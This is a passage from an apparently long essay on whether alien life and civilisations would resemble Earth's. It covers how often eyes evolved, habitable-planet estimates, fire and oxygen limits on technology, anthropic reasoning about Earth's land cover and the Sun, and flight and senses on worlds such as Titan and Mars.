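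If a lens eye evolves so quickly, we need another explanation for why so many animals lack one. The *Nautilus*, a relative of the octopus with a coiled shell, has a large eye with perhaps a million receptors, an adjustable pupil and muscles that keep it steady as the animal rocks. Yet after about half a billion years, the eye still has a pinhole and no lens. Land points out that almost any blob of jelly behind the pupil would make the image sharper and brighter, and he finds the lack of a lens more mysterious than the origin of good eyes.

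The *Nautilus* is an extreme case, but roughly half of all animal phyla have eyes, and in nearly all of those the eyes have stayed poor. Nilsson thinks that most of these animals have no use for better ones. A velvet worm hunts by touch and smell at night, and needs only enough vision to find a damp log before dawn. Seeing prey at a distance takes a larger eye, which is of little use without a brain that can pick out small moving objects and a body that can chase them. This suggests that simple eyes are much more likely than sharp ones on other planets, and that sharp eyes will mostly belong to large, active animals.

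### How independent were the origins?

Eyes are a standard example of deep homology. All animal opsins descend from a single protein that evolved about 800 million years ago. Each opsin holds a molecule made from vitamin A that changes shape when it absorbs a photon, which triggers a signal in the cell. The two main types of receptor cell, one with cilia and the other with microvilli, are also very old, and all the major animal groups except sponges have both.

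A gene called *Pax-6* helps to start the development of eyes in animals as different as mice and flies. In 1995 Walter Gehring's laboratory activated the mouse version of the gene in fruit fly embryos, and the flies grew extra eyes in odd places such as their legs. Gehring concluded that all eyes descend from one prototype. If so, the many origins of eyes would look more like Gouldian repetitions.

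But the extra eyes were fly eyes, not mouse eyes, so *Pax-6* can switch on the development of an eye without determining what kind. Experiments show that it does not cause the arrangement of lens and retina, and Powell and Mariscal therefore do not think sharing the gene makes the evolution of these eyes any less independent. Land adds that some animals without eyes, including corals and a well-studied roundworm, have *Pax-6* or a closely related gene. In vertebrates, it also helps form the nervous system and the lining of the nose. *Pax-6* could be a general-purpose switch that separate lineages each came to use in making eyes.

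Powell and Mariscal also note that the common ancestor of flies, octopuses and vertebrates probably had no complex eyes, even if it had *Pax-6* and both types of receptor cell. Different lineages then evolved lenses made from a wide variety of proteins, which suggests that suitable materials are common. The need to be transparent and focus light explains the similarity of these lenses much better than any shared ingredient does.

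To check how much separately evolved eyes have in common, Picciani and colleagues compared gene activity in a box jellyfish, a moon jellyfish and a hydrozoan, whose lineages had each evolved eyes independently. Most of the activity in the eye-bearing tissues was specific to one species, and it differed more between species than activity in the tissue around the mouth and stomach, which the three probably inherited from a common ancestor. All three still used relatives of genes that other animals use for vision. An earlier study, *Prolific Origination of Eyes in Cnidaria with Co-option of Non-visual Opsins* (Picciani, Kerlin and colleagues, 2018), had found that the separately evolved eyes used opsins that already had other functions. The comparison of gene activity is fairly rough, because the tissues contained much more than eyes and the team had only one sample of each tissue from the box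 jellyfish.

Powell and Mariscal conclude that complex eyes would very probably evolve again if light-sensing cells already existed. They leave open whether those cells would evolve in another history of life. By one account, the light-sensing cells of animals have a single origin in ancient bacteria, though that alone does not show that light sensing was unlikely to evolve.

The flat-prior estimate depends heavily on the answer to this question. If light receptors evolved once and image-forming eyes then evolved from them ten times, the chance that a replay starting with the receptors produces no image-forming eyes is only 1 in 2,048. For a replay from the beginning of life, the chance is about 25%, almost entirely because suitable receptors might never evolve.

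The second figure is probably too pessimistic. Bacteria have light-sensitive proteins, also called opsins, that belong to a different family, and plants detect light with other proteins. Nilsson thinks that animal opsins evolved from a receptor for melatonin, a hormone that light destroys, and that this receptor may have served as a crude light detector. If we count only the animal and bacterial opsins as independent origins of a usable receptor, the chance of a replay without eyes falls to about 13%. Light detectors seem to evolve fairly readily, though one that can tell day from night may be much too slow or insensitive for vision.

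### Evolving eyes in a computer

Biologists cannot rerun the evolution of animal eyes, but Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025), in *What if eye...?*, simulated a simplified version. Their animals were small spheres that could steer and change speed, each controlled by a neural network. The first generation came from random mutations of an animal with one eye and one receptor. Further mutations could add or remove eyes and receptors or change where the eyes pointed. Each generation had 16 animals. Every animal learned its task from scratch by trial and error, in up to a million steps, and the program used their scores to choose the next generation's designs.

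The two main experiments differed only in the task. In the first, the animals had to get through a maze as fast as possible without hitting the walls. In the second, they had to find "food" among "poison" in an open space, and the two differed only in the orientation of their stripes. The researchers ran each experiment five times from different random starting populations.

After 50 generations, most of the maze runners had about seven eyes spread around the body, with four receptors in each, which gave them a wide but coarse view. The food finders had two forward-facing eyes with 225 receptors in each, so they saw a narrower area in finer detail.

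Some early generations of the maze runners had many eyes with a single receptor each, but Tiwary and colleagues liken the final design to the eyes of Strepsiptera, an unusual group of parasitic insects whose eyes consist of small "eyelets" with several receptors each. In a preprint from January 2025, they had called the maze runners' eyes "compound-type". The change of label matters for convergence, because the result matches the eyes of most insects only if it is described loosely. The team thinks the maze runners did not end up with ordinary compound eyes because the simulation lacked some things that favour them in nature, such as the way small units pack together and the pooling of signals between them.

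In another experiment, the food finders kept their two eyes, but for the first 30 generations only the pupil could change. It shrank almost to a pinhole, and then performance levelled off because the image was too dark. The *Nautilus* faces the same trade-off. The researchers then let a transparent element in front of the receptors change its shape and its power to bend light. Performance fell at first, since most random shapes scatter light, but the element gradually became a focusing lens and the pupil opened up again, so the animals no longer faced the trade-off.

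Lund University's *Researchers create AI animals that simulate the evolution of vision* says that nobody gave the animals any instructions. That is true of the shape of their eyes, but the researchers specified much else. They rewarded the animals for moving through the maze or towards the food, and penalised them for hitting walls or reaching the poison. They placed the eyes around the equator of a sphere, required the left and right sides to match, and let the maze runners add receptors only in a horizontal row. Each simulated gene directly controlled a trait, such as the number of eyes, whereas real genes act through the growth of an embryo. The animals had light receptors from the start and no other way to sense things at a distance.

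The project's website, *Artificial Cambrian Intelligence*, describes this work as a way to "replay evolution". The simulation resembles a replay under identical conditions, one of the two kinds that Beatty found in Gould's writing. Five runs per task gave similar results, so chance made little difference within the range of designs that the program allowed. The simulation is much less useful as a replay from different conditions, because every run used the same simple body and the same ways of changing it. Powell and Mariscal found a milder form of this problem with the *Anolis* lizards.

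The simulation is better evidence that different tasks favour different eyes. In nature, animals use their eyes for many things, so biologists find it hard to tell which use shaped which feature. Here the researchers could change only the task, and the simulated animals evolved very different eyes under the same laws of optics. To predict the eyes of an alien species, we would therefore need to know how it lives as well as how light behaves on its planet.

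## What kinds of worlds would advanced civilisations come from?

The fourth premise of the argument for similar civilisations is that their home worlds pose similar problems. To judge it, we need to distinguish habitable environments from the places where civilisations arise. An environment is habitable if life could start and persist there, whether or not it resembles Earth's surface. Astronomers have started to measure parts of the distribution of habitable environments, but the distribution of places where civilisations arise also depends on which environments let a species develop advanced technology.

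### Rocky planets and red dwarfs

A star's habitable zone is the range of orbits in which a rocky planet with an atmosphere like Earth's could have liquid water on its surface. One climate model puts the Sun's zone between 0.99 and 1.70 times Earth's distance from the Sun. Astronomers call this the conservative zone, and they define a wider, optimistic zone by assuming that Venus and Mars both had surface water when they were young. A planet in either zone may still be uninhabitable, and a moon with an ocean under its ice could be habitable far outside both.

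Most estimates of how common such planets are come from NASA's Kepler telescope. Between 2009 and 2013, it monitored more than 150,000 stars for the slight dimming caused by a planet passing in front. *Are We There Yet?* (Fernandes, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) gives the Kepler team's final estimate as 0.37 to 0.60 rocky planets per Sun-like star in the conservative zone, and 0.58 to 0.88 in the optimistic one.

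Other estimates from Kepler data differ by more than a factor of ten. In *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult*, Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues (2025) attribute this mainly to a shortage of detections. Most Sun-like stars vary in brightness more than the Sun does, which makes small planets harder to detect. The telescope also produced false signals that repeated about every 372 days, close to an Earth year, and after four years it could no longer point steadily at the same stars. Researchers therefore have to extrapolate from larger planets on shorter orbits.

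The results also depend on how "Earth-sized" is defined. In one study, lowering the minimum from 0.75 to 0.5 times Earth's radius more than doubled the estimate. *Modeling the Impact of Unresolved Stellar Companions on Detection Sensitivity* (2026) suggests that the true figure is probably somewhat higher than Kepler's data imply, because unseen companion stars make planets harder to detect. According to *Reassessment of Planetary Parameters and Statistical Validation* (2026), astronomers had not identified a true Earth analogue orbiting a Sun-like star as of November 2026.

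About three-quarters of all stars are red dwarfs, which are smaller, cooler and much longer-lived than the Sun. Stars of the Sun's type make up only about 7%, according to *Exoplanets beyond the Conservative Habitable Zone* (2025). Gillis, Cloutier and Pass searched for planets around 8,134 of the smaller red dwarfs and estimated 0.14 ± 0.09 Earth-sized planets per star in the optimistic habitable zone (*TESS Planet Occurrence Rates Reveal the Disappearance of the Radius Valley*, 2026). Fernandes and colleagues list earlier estimates for red dwarfs of 16%, 24% and 33%.

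The astronomer David Kipping counts about five red dwarfs for every Sun-like star, where "Sun-like" includes stars somewhat hotter and cooler than the Sun. If Sun-like stars average 0.7 rocky planets in their optimistic zones and red dwarfs average 0.14, the two groups have equal numbers of these planets. If red dwarfs average 0.33, they have about 70% of the total. These shares are approximate because the surveys count slightly different ranges of planet size.

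Planets in a red dwarf's habitable zone orbit so close to the star that most are probably tidally locked, with one side always facing it. Bryson and colleagues call the habitability of such planets an open question.

### Oceans and ice

Astronomers know much less about how many habitable planets have dry land. Gillis and colleagues' results support the idea that many planets between Earth and Neptune in size are rich in water, at least around red dwarfs. But nobody has mapped the oceans of a rocky planet outside the Solar System, so estimates of their extent come from models or reasoning about Earth's oceans.

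Ice-covered oceans may be more common than open ones. Sandora (2025), in *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*, counts three moons of Jupiter and three of Saturn with oceans under their ice, and assumes that giant planets elsewhere have similar numbers. The resulting figures imply a little over two such moons for every Earth-like planet. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) gives 1,000 ice-covered planets for every Earth-like one.

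Estimates also depend on whether researchers include rogue planets, which have escaped from their stars. Some could keep an ocean liquid under thick ice for billions of years. Sandora cites an estimate of 21 rogue planets per star, with a range of 8 to 44.

Ice-covered oceans could be numerous and still contain little life. The ice blocks most of the light, and without photosynthesis a biosphere might be less than a thousandth of the size it could otherwise reach. Oxygen would probably be scarce too. However, cracks in the ice could let in some light, and most of the liquid water in the Solar System is under the ice of its outer moons.

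### From habitable worlds to civilisations

To get from the first distribution to the second, we use the same weighting as before, with E for a kind of environment and C for an advanced civilisation:

P(E | C) ∝ P(E) × P(C | E)

Sandora uses the same method for observers, multiplying the number of sites of each kind by their relative habitability.

Suppose 90% of habitable settings are ice-covered oceans and the other 10% are land worlds, with dry land and oxygen-rich air. If a land world is 1,000 times as likely as an ocean to produce a civilisation, the weights are 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the oceans and 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 for the land worlds, so about 99% of civilisations come from land worlds. If a land world is only twice as likely, the weights are 0.9 and 0.2, and the land worlds' share falls to about 18%.

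The answer also changes if ice-covered oceans are more common than this. The table gives the share of civilisations from land worlds in each case.

| How much likelier a land world is to produce a civilisation | Oceans are 90% of settings | Oceans outnumber land worlds 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 18% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 times | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 times | Over 99.9% | 99.9% |

A planetary survey could show which column is closer to the truth, but to choose between the rows, we need to know how much harder it is to develop technology under the ice.

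### Fire, dry land and gravity

The best-developed argument that technology needs a particular kind of world is about fire. In *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres*, Balbi and Frank (2023) argue that a species can build something like a radio telescope only if its planet's atmosphere contains enough oxygen for things to burn in the open air. In experiments with paper, burning stopped when oxygen fell below about 16% of the air. Ignition was unlikely below 18.5% and certain only above 20%. Balbi and Frank set the threshold for technology at about 18%, compared with 21% in Earth's air.

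Their reason is metalworking. Copper melts at 1,083°C and iron at 1,535°C, and until the early industrial era people reached such temperatures by burning wood or charcoal. Fire also let them bake bricks, and later industries used its heat to refine oil and make fertiliser.

Animals need less oxygen than fires do. Simple multicellular organisms can live in 0.2% oxygen, and animals the size of the smallest mammals probably need about 12%. A planet with 15% oxygen could have intelligent animals that cannot light a fire. Earth may have had too little oxygen for fire between about 200 and 180 million years ago.

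Other chemicals that support burning, such as fluorine and chlorine, are poor substitutes for oxygen because they are too reactive to build up in an atmosphere. A species could also get heat from focused starlight, volcanic areas or natural nuclear reactors. Balbi and Frank reply that burning plant matter is easier because the fuel is widespread and portable, and a fire keeps itself going. This is a good reason to expect technology to develop faster with fire, but weaker evidence that a species with millions of years to experiment could never develop technology without fire.

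Dry land matters largely because it gives a species access to air. *A Bayesian Analysis of Technological Intelligence in Land and Oceans* (2023) suggests that fire would be impossible in many, perhaps most, ocean habitats because they lack fuel, heat or a chemical to burn the fuel with. In principle, an underwater species could get intense heat where strongly reactive chemicals occur together, but nobody has identified a specific substitute for fire. The ocean floor may contain plenty of metal ore, but an underwater species would still need a way to smelt it.

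Gravity affects how easily a civilisation can leave its planet. A rocket's mass at launch, divided by the mass left once its fuel is gone, has to be at least

e^(v/u)

where v is the speed it needs to reach and u is the speed of its exhaust. Escaping Earth takes 11.2 km per second. With an exhaust speed of 4.5 km per second, typical of a good chemical rocket, every tonne that escapes requires about 12 tonnes at launch. On a planet with Earth's density but 1.6 times its radius, close to the usual upper limit for rocky planets, the escape speed is 17.9 km per second and the figure rises to about 54 tonnes. These figures ignore air resistance, and the final tonne has to include tanks and engines as well as cargo.

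Strong gravity would therefore make space travel difficult for a species on one of the largest rocky planets, but it would not stop that species from developing radio or computers. An icy moon such as Europa has weak gravity and is easy to escape, but a species living in its ocean would first have to get through perhaps 20 km of ice.

### Is Earth rare, or just particular?

In their book *Rare Earth* (2000), Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee argued that complex life depends on an unusual combination of conditions. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) lists many of the conditions that people cite in support of this view:

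- a quiet region of the galaxy and a stable, long-lived star
- giant planets that reduce the number of impacts
- a large moon that steadies the planet's tilt
- plate tectonics, which help regulate the climate and recycle vital elements
- a magnetic field that protects against radiation

If seven such features were all necessary, and each occurred independently on one planet in ten, only one planet in ten million would have them all. Civilisations would be rare, but their home worlds would be very similar, which would support the fourth premise.

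Critics object that such lists treat Earth's features as requirements. The argument works only if each feature is both rare and necessary, and often we don't know whether it is either. Kipping (2025), in *Solar Hegemony*, points out that astronomers can't yet measure how many rocky planets have large moons. Any planet is unique if we describe it in enough detail. Intelligent beings in the ocean of an icy moon could make a similar list, with strong tides to warm the water and thick ice to block radiation, and conclude that intelligent life couldn't arise on a bare planet like Earth.

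Scherf and Lammer (2025) quantify the argument further in *How common are biological ETIs in the Galaxy?* They assume that a technological species needs a rocky planet with dry land, some form of tectonics and an atmosphere made mostly of nitrogen and oxygen. They set the minimum oxygen level at 18%, in line with the level needed for fire.

The calculation also depends on carbon dioxide. Photosynthesis needs it, and a higher level helps prevent the atmosphere from escaping into space. Too much would poison animals or overheat the planet. Plate tectonics regulates the level by recycling carbon through the interior, but rocks gradually lock more of it away. On Earth, photosynthesis will probably fail for lack of carbon dioxide in 200 million to 1 billion years.

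Astrobiology.com's *How common are biological ETIs in the galaxy* (2025) reports that a planet with 10% carbon dioxide in its air could sustain a biosphere for 4.2 billion years, and one with 1% for at most 3.1 billion. Scherf and Lammer compared these figures with the 4.5 billion years that technological life took to evolve on Earth. They concluded that, even with 10% carbon dioxide, civilisations would have to last at least 280,000 years on average for one other to exist in the Milky Way now. For ten others to exist, they would have to last more than 10 million years on average. The nearest civilisation might be about 33,000 light years away.

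These figures are far more uncertain than they look. *Eta-Earth Revisited II* (Scherf, Lammer and Sproß, 2024), the earlier study they build on, estimated the maximum number of suitable planets in the galaxy. For atmospheres with up to 10% carbon dioxide, the central estimate was 250,000, with an error range from about 10,000 to 7.4 million. For those with up to 1%, it was 60,000, with a range from about 1,000 to 2.8 million. Both studies leave out the chances that life, photosynthesis, complex organisms and technology will arise, because nobody can yet estimate them.

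In *Eta-Earth Revisited I* (2025), Scherf and Lammer define an Earth-like habitat by assuming that alien animals have roughly the same limits for oxygen, nitrogen and carbon dioxide as animals on Earth, though they acknowledge that life elsewhere may tolerate other levels. Because this definition excludes all other worlds from the start, their work can estimate how many civilisations could come from worlds like ours, but it cannot show that civilisations come only from such worlds. Their assumptions therefore matter more than their totals for the question of how similar civilisations are.

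### What can our own location tell us?

We know of one civilisation, and it comes from a planet with dry land and oxygen-rich air. If we can treat ourselves as a random sample of civilisations, this is some evidence about the weighting. In the earlier example, 99% of civilisations come from land worlds if those worlds have a thousandfold advantage, and 18% do if they have a twofold one. We are therefore about 5.5 times as likely to come from a land world if the advantage is thousandfold than if it is twofold. This would raise the probability of a thousandfold advantage from 50% to about 85%.

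The cosmologist Fergus Simpson has used similar reasoning to infer what other inhabited planets are like, including their size. Suppose nine small planets have a billion inhabitants each and one large planet has 11 billion. Then 55% of all inhabitants live on the large planet, even though it is only one of ten. If larger planets usually have more inhabitants, a randomly chosen individual is likely to live on an unusually large one. Simpson inferred that Earth is probably larger than most inhabited planets, and that any given planet with intelligent life has a 95% chance of having a radius less than 1.2 times Earth's.

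This argument is based on sampling individuals, whereas the weighting formula counts civilisations. In the example, a random individual probably comes from the large planet, even though most civilisations are on small ones. If Simpson is right, our planet is a typical size for an individual's home but unusually large for a civilisation's.

Simpson's other argument is about water. In *Bayesian evidence for the prevalence of waterworlds* (Simpson, 2016), he notes that the amount of water on a planet and the capacity of its basins can each vary enormously. Without some process to match them, most habitable planets should be almost all land or almost all ocean. Earth has both, with oceans covering 71% of its surface. It has about four times the water needed to cover half its surface. If it had ten times that amount, almost no land would remain.

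Earth could have this balance by luck, or because geological processes tend to match the amount of water to the size of the basins. Simpson favours a third explanation, observer selection. If most habitable planets have too much water for land animals, land animals will find themselves on the unusual planets that still have some land, though often not much. He found that Earth's ocean cover was about six times as likely under this explanation as without selection, and predicted that most habitable planets are more than 90% ocean.

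In *What to make of the Earth's curiously intermediate land fraction?*, Kipping (2026) tested how much we can learn from Earth's 29% land cover with fewer assumptions. He compared four models, in which the chance of observers rises with the amount of land, rises with the amount of ocean, is highest when the two are equal, or depends on neither. If the chance is proportional to land in the first model and to ocean in the second, Earth favours the ocean model by 0.708/0.292, or about 2.4 to 1.

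The model with equal amounts of land and ocean did best, but it beat the worst by less than 3 to 1. Kipping set the threshold for strong evidence at 10 to 1 and estimated that reaching it would take at least a dozen inhabited planets. Earth is evidence against more extreme versions of the land model, such as one in which half of all inhabited planets are at least 82% land.

### Why do we orbit a yellow star?

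Red dwarfs are so common that it seems odd we don't orbit one. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Wolf (2017), in *Why do we find ourselves around a yellow star*, considered our position only a slight anomaly. Sandora's calculation shows why we can learn little from the numbers of stars alone. If red stars outnumber yellow ones by 7 to 3 and each red star is eight times as likely to have observers, about 5% of observers would still orbit yellow stars.

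The puzzle is greater if we also consider how long stars last. *Formulation and Resolutions of the Red Sky Paradox* (Kipping, 2021) reports that red dwarfs are about five times as common as Sun-like stars and live about 20 times as long. If intelligence evolves rarely and at random times, red dwarfs should produce about a hundred times as many intelligent species as Sun-like stars. If it evolves quickly wherever it can, their longer lives make little difference, and about one intelligent species in six should orbit a Sun-like star.

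Kipping suggests that we could simply be unusual, or that red dwarfs could have fewer habitable planets, planets that stay habitable for less time, or conditions that make intelligence less likely. The survey by Gillis and colleagues somewhat supports the idea that red dwarfs have fewer planets. If each has only a fifth as many suitable planets as a Sun-like star, as in the rough calculation above, the imbalance falls from 100:1 to about 20:1.

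In *Solar Hegemony*, Kipping adds a second oddity, which is that we live in roughly the first 0.1% of the 10 trillion years or so that stars will shine. He compared the possibility that both oddities are luck with models in which small stars never produce observers or planets stop being suitable after a certain time. The data favoured these models over luck by about 1,600 to 1. Shortening the time available on each planet could not by itself explain both oddities. Even the most cautious version of his analysis implied that stars below about a third of the Sun's mass do not produce observers. If so, civilisations come from a narrower range of environments than rocky planets in general offer, which gives the fourth premise some support.

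These arguments depend on treating ourselves as a random sample, but it is hard to say which group we are a sample of. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Our early date needs explaining if we are a sample of all observers who will ever live, but not if we are a sample of those alive today, in which case the long future of red dwarfs is irrelevant. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that the choice of class makes no real difference as long as the class is large enough for the question.

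Brewer and colleagues also discuss an approach, proposed by Radford Neal in 2006, that doesn't use sampling. It is based only on the probability that someone with exactly our memories exists somewhere. Adding billions of observers around red dwarfs doesn't lower that probability, so the fact that we orbit a yellow star is not evidence against such observers. They reject this approach because it favours any theory that fills the universe with people, since more people means more chances for someone exactly like us to exist. Using their own method, which includes sampling, they conclude that life around red dwarfs may be uncommon but could continue far into the future.

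Even if sampling is legitimate, a single observation can mislead. Brewer and colleagues imagine Alice, who has spent her life in a cell and knows that she was born in Wales but not how many people live in any country. If she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Wales has more people than the United States, her birthplace should raise that probability to 75%. Her reasoning is sound, but the United States has about a hundred times as many people as Wales.

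## What happens to the predictions when environments differ?

The lift equation holds on every planet with an atmosphere, but it gives different results for thin and dense air. Universal physics therefore predicts a mapping, a rule that assigns likely traits to each kind of environment, rather than one list of traits for all living worlds. Two planets that follow the same rule can have very different animals. In the formula for the share of civilisations with a trait, the mapping is the factor P(T | E, C), the chance that a civilisation from environment E has trait T. If this factor is high for almost every environment, we can predict the trait without knowing which worlds civilisations come from. But if it changes sharply between environments, the accuracy of the prediction depends on how well we know those worlds.

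### Flight on Titan and Mars

For an animal of fixed mass, wing area and lift coefficient in level flight, solving the lift equation for speed gives

v ∝ √(g / ρ)

where g is the strength of gravity and ρ is the density of the air. If the ratio of lift to drag stays the same, drag is proportional to g, and multiplying it by speed gives the power:

P ∝ g × √(g / ρ) = g^1.5 / ρ^0.5

*Energetics of rotary-wing exploration of Titan*, by Langelaan, Schmitz and colleagues, reports the same dependence on gravity and density for the minimum power a rotor needs to hover. The table applies the two formulas to three other worlds, with Earth's value set to 1 in every column.

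| World | Gravity | Air density | Flying speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan, Saturn's largest moon | 0.14 | 4.4 | 0.18 | 0.024 |
| Mars | 0.38 | About 0.015 | About 5 | About 1.9 |
| Venus | 0.90 | 53 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

On Earth, the 1 kg bird from the earlier example has to fly at about 7 metres per second to stay up, and cruising takes about 10 watts. On Titan it could stay up at 1.2 metres per second, which is walking pace, and cruise on a quarter of a watt. On Mars it would have to fly at about 35 metres per second, and cruising would take about 19 watts. Its flight muscles can supply about 41 watts, so it might be able to cruise on Mars, but getting up to 35 metres per second from a standing start would be much harder.

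Titan's thick air and weak gravity would make flight easy, but fliers there would not necessarily have the broad wings we know. A flier could use these conditions to fly slowly, or it could have about a thirtieth of an Earth bird's wing area and fly just as fast. For the 1 kg bird, that would be about 62 square centimetres, slightly more than the area of a playing card.

In *Dragonfly*, Lorenz, Turtle and colleagues (2018) describe a rotorcraft that NASA has since chosen to send to Titan. They find that flight there takes about one-fortieth of the power it takes on Earth, but they call energy the fundamental limitation on exploring the surface. Sunlight is about 100 times weaker at Titan's distance from the Sun than at Earth's, and haze weakens it by another factor of 10. If Titan's food supply were smaller than Earth's in proportion to its sunlight, flying would use about 25 times as large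 a share of it as on Earth.

The formulas also leave out temperature. Titan's surface is −179°C. Langelaan and colleagues consider a 1 kg helicopter that needs less than 4 watts of aerodynamic power to hover there, but 20 watts for its electronics, instruments and heating. An animal that kept itself warm could also use most of its energy to do so. On Venus, flight would take about an eighth of the power it does on Earth, but the surface is hot enough to melt lead.

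### Seeing in red light, murk and darkness

A red dwarf with a surface temperature of 3,000 kelvin shines most strongly at a wavelength of about 970 nanometres, in the infrared, whereas the Sun's peak is at about 500. A planet that received as much energy from such a star as Earth does from the Sun would get roughly a fifth as much visible light. Daylight there would still be far brighter than good indoor lighting, so eyes like ours would work.

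Eyes tuned to infrared would have more light to use, but because of diffraction they would have to be about twice as wide as ours to see equally fine detail. Infrared photons also carry less energy, so heat would more often trigger any molecule sensitive enough to detect them. Underwater, infrared would be almost useless, because light of 1,000 nanometres loses most of its strength within about 3 cm. So we could expect eyes on such a planet without knowing which wavelengths they would detect.

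Eyes could work in much dimmer light than Earth's. Titan's surface gets about a thousandth of Earth's daylight, most of it red or infrared. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that this is still about 1,000 times as bright as full moonlight, with visibility of about 10 km. An eye could collect as many photons there as on Earth if its opening were about 32 times as wide, and a much smaller opening would be enough if the eye formed a coarser image.

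Murk is harder to overcome. Suppose an object in cloudy water loses 63% of its remaining contrast with every metre of distance. An eye that can detect a contrast of 1% will see the object from 4.6 metres away. To detect a tenth of that contrast, the eye needs 100 times as much light, so its pupil has to be ten times as wide. This increases its range to only 6.9 metres. Once an animal in such water has a reasonably good eye, it gains little from a larger one.

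Almost no sunlight would reach an ocean under 20 km of ice, but hot vents glow faintly, and living things can produce light, an ability that has evolved dozens of times on Earth. Many deep-sea animals have good eyes for seeing light from other living things, but most of them descend from ancestors that could already see. In an ocean that had always been dark, eyes and light signals would each have little use until the other had evolved. Light given off as a by-product of some chemical reactions might be enough to start their evolution, but eyes are a much less safe prediction here than under a red sun.

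### Echolocation and electric sensing

Animals that cannot rely on light have other ways to sense things at a distance. Bats and dolphins make sounds and listen for the echoes. Some fish produce a weak electric field around themselves and detect how nearby objects distort it. The table compares these senses with vision, using approximate figures that vary a lot between species.

| Sense | Users on Earth | Range | Detail | Energy cost |
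|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Most large, active animals | Kilometres in clear air, tens of metres in clear water | About one arcminute in humans | The light is free, but the eyes and visual parts of the brain can use 5–15% of a small fish's resting energy |
| Echolocation | Bats, toothed whales, a few birds | Several metres for a bat hunting insects, about 100 metres for a dolphin | A few degrees in direction, about a centimetre in distance | Little extra for a bat in flight, unless its calls are very loud |
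| Active electric sensing | Two groups of freshwater fish | A few centimetres for small prey, about a body length for large objects | Blurred, with no equivalent of a lens | From about 3% to 30% of resting energy |

Physics explains much of the difference in range. Sound spreads out on its way to an object and again on its way back, so the strength of an echo from a small object falls with the fourth power of distance. To double its range, a bat has to call with 16 times the power. Extending the range of the electric sense is even harder. Far from a fish, its field weakens with the cube of distance, and so does the disturbance that a small object makes in the field. The fish would therefore need a field about 64 times as strong to double its range.

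In a dark ocean, large and fast animals would probably do better with echolocation, because sound travels well through water and dolphins can detect prey long before reaching it. Active electric sensing would suit slow animals in tight spaces, although salt water conducts so well that it would largely short-circuit the field. Sharks avoid this problem by detecting the fields their prey produce, but only within about half a metre. In Titan's air, sound travels at 195 metres per second, compared with 340 on Earth. A call of a given pitch would have a shorter wavelength there, so its echoes could reveal finer detail.

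Echolocation and electric sensing did not evolve very independently on Earth. Bats and toothed whales both inherited mammalian ears and voices, and some of the same hearing genes changed in both. The two groups of electric fish, one African and one South American, each evolved electric organs from muscle or nerve cells that fish already had. Oilbirds and some swiftlets also echolocate, though crudely. The case for expecting these senses on other planets therefore depends more on the physics of sound and electricity than on the number of times they evolved here.

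### Eyes and wings that stopped being useful

If traits depend on the environment, a lineage that moves to a new environment should sometimes lose traits its ancestors evolved. The Mexican tetra, a small fish, has done this repeatedly. Tetras in rivers have normal eyes, but about 30 populations live in caves, and many of these are blind. Embryos in the blind populations begin to grow eyes, which then degenerate.

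Biologists disagree about how much of this eye loss is due to selection. Eyes take energy that a cave fish could use for other things. Mutations that damage eyes also do no harm in the dark, so they can build up by chance, and some of the genes involved may have spread because they also improve taste or enlarge the jaws. Darkness matters in all three explanations. The broken genes differ between caves. When researchers crossed blind fish from different caves, some of the offspring could see because each parent had working copies of genes that were broken in the other.

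Birds provide a much larger set of cases, but humans have driven most flightless species extinct. *Anthropogenic extinctions conceal widespread evolution of flightlessness in birds* (Sayol, Steinbauer and colleagues, 2020) lists 581 bird species that died out as humans spread around the world. Of these, 166 (29%) could not fly, compared with about 60 (0.5%) of the 10,964 living species. Including the extinct birds increases the total number of species by only 5%, but it roughly quadruples the number of flightless species.

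When extinct species are counted, birds have lost flight independently at least 150 times, in more than half of all bird orders. The true number is probably higher, since *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* (Cooke, Sayol and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 55% of the bird species humans have wiped out are still undiscovered.

Many of these losses happened on islands without ground-hunting mammals. The University of Bayreuth's *Large number of extinct bird species leads to misinterpretation of evolutionary dynamics* (2020) reports that Hawaii and New Zealand each had more than 20 flightless species. Flight takes a lot of energy and limits a bird's size and weight, so birds with few predators can benefit from losing it. National Geographic's *On islands even flying birds are edging towards flightlessness* describes a comparison of 868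 species in which Natalie Wright found that even island birds that still fly are evolving towards flightlessness.

Ancestry still makes a difference. *Rapid loss of flight in the Aldabra white-throated rail* notes that rails have lost flight more often than any other bird family. More than a quarter of living rail species are flightless. The environment affects the odds of losing flight but doesn't determine the outcome, since many other birds have lived on islands for a long time and can still fly.

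Losing a trait is also much easier than gaining one, because it requires no new machinery. The 150 losses show when flight's drawbacks outweigh its benefits, but not how readily a lineage could evolve flight where it would be useful. On a planet with few ground predators, we should expect fewer fliers, even if the air is ideal for flight.

### Does repetition depend on similar environments?

Labels such as island and mainland, or cave and river, describe environments very roughly. Two fish studies tested whether finer differences also affect how closely evolution repeats itself.

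In *Contrasting effects of environment and genetics generate a continuum of parallel evolution*, Stuart, Veen and colleagues (2017) compared 16 pairs of threespine stickleback populations on Vancouver Island. These small fish moved from the sea into many lakes and streams after the last ice age. Each pair consisted of one population from a lake and one from the stream joined to it. If only the type of habitat mattered, lake fish should have differed from stream fish in the same way in every pair.

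Some traits differed in the same direction in most pairs. In 14 of the 16, for example, lake fish had more gill rakers, the comb-like structures that hold food in the mouth, than stream fish. Stuart and colleagues also combined 84 traits into a single direction of change from lake to stream for each pair, then measured the angles between these directions. An angle of 0° would mean that the fish in two pairs had changed in the same way, 90° that the changes were unrelated, and 180° that they were opposite. The average angle was 81°, and individual angles ranged from 30° to 135°.

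The researchers then did the same for the environments, using measurements such as depth, water flow, vegetation, diet and parasites. Pairs whose environments differed in more similar ways had fish that had changed in more similar ways, with a correlation of 0.29. This relationship is real but weak, and accounts for about 8% of the variation in the angles. The rest could come from chance, genetic differences or unmeasured features of the environment. How far the fish in a pair had diverged depended more on interbreeding, since populations that exchanged more migrants remained more alike.

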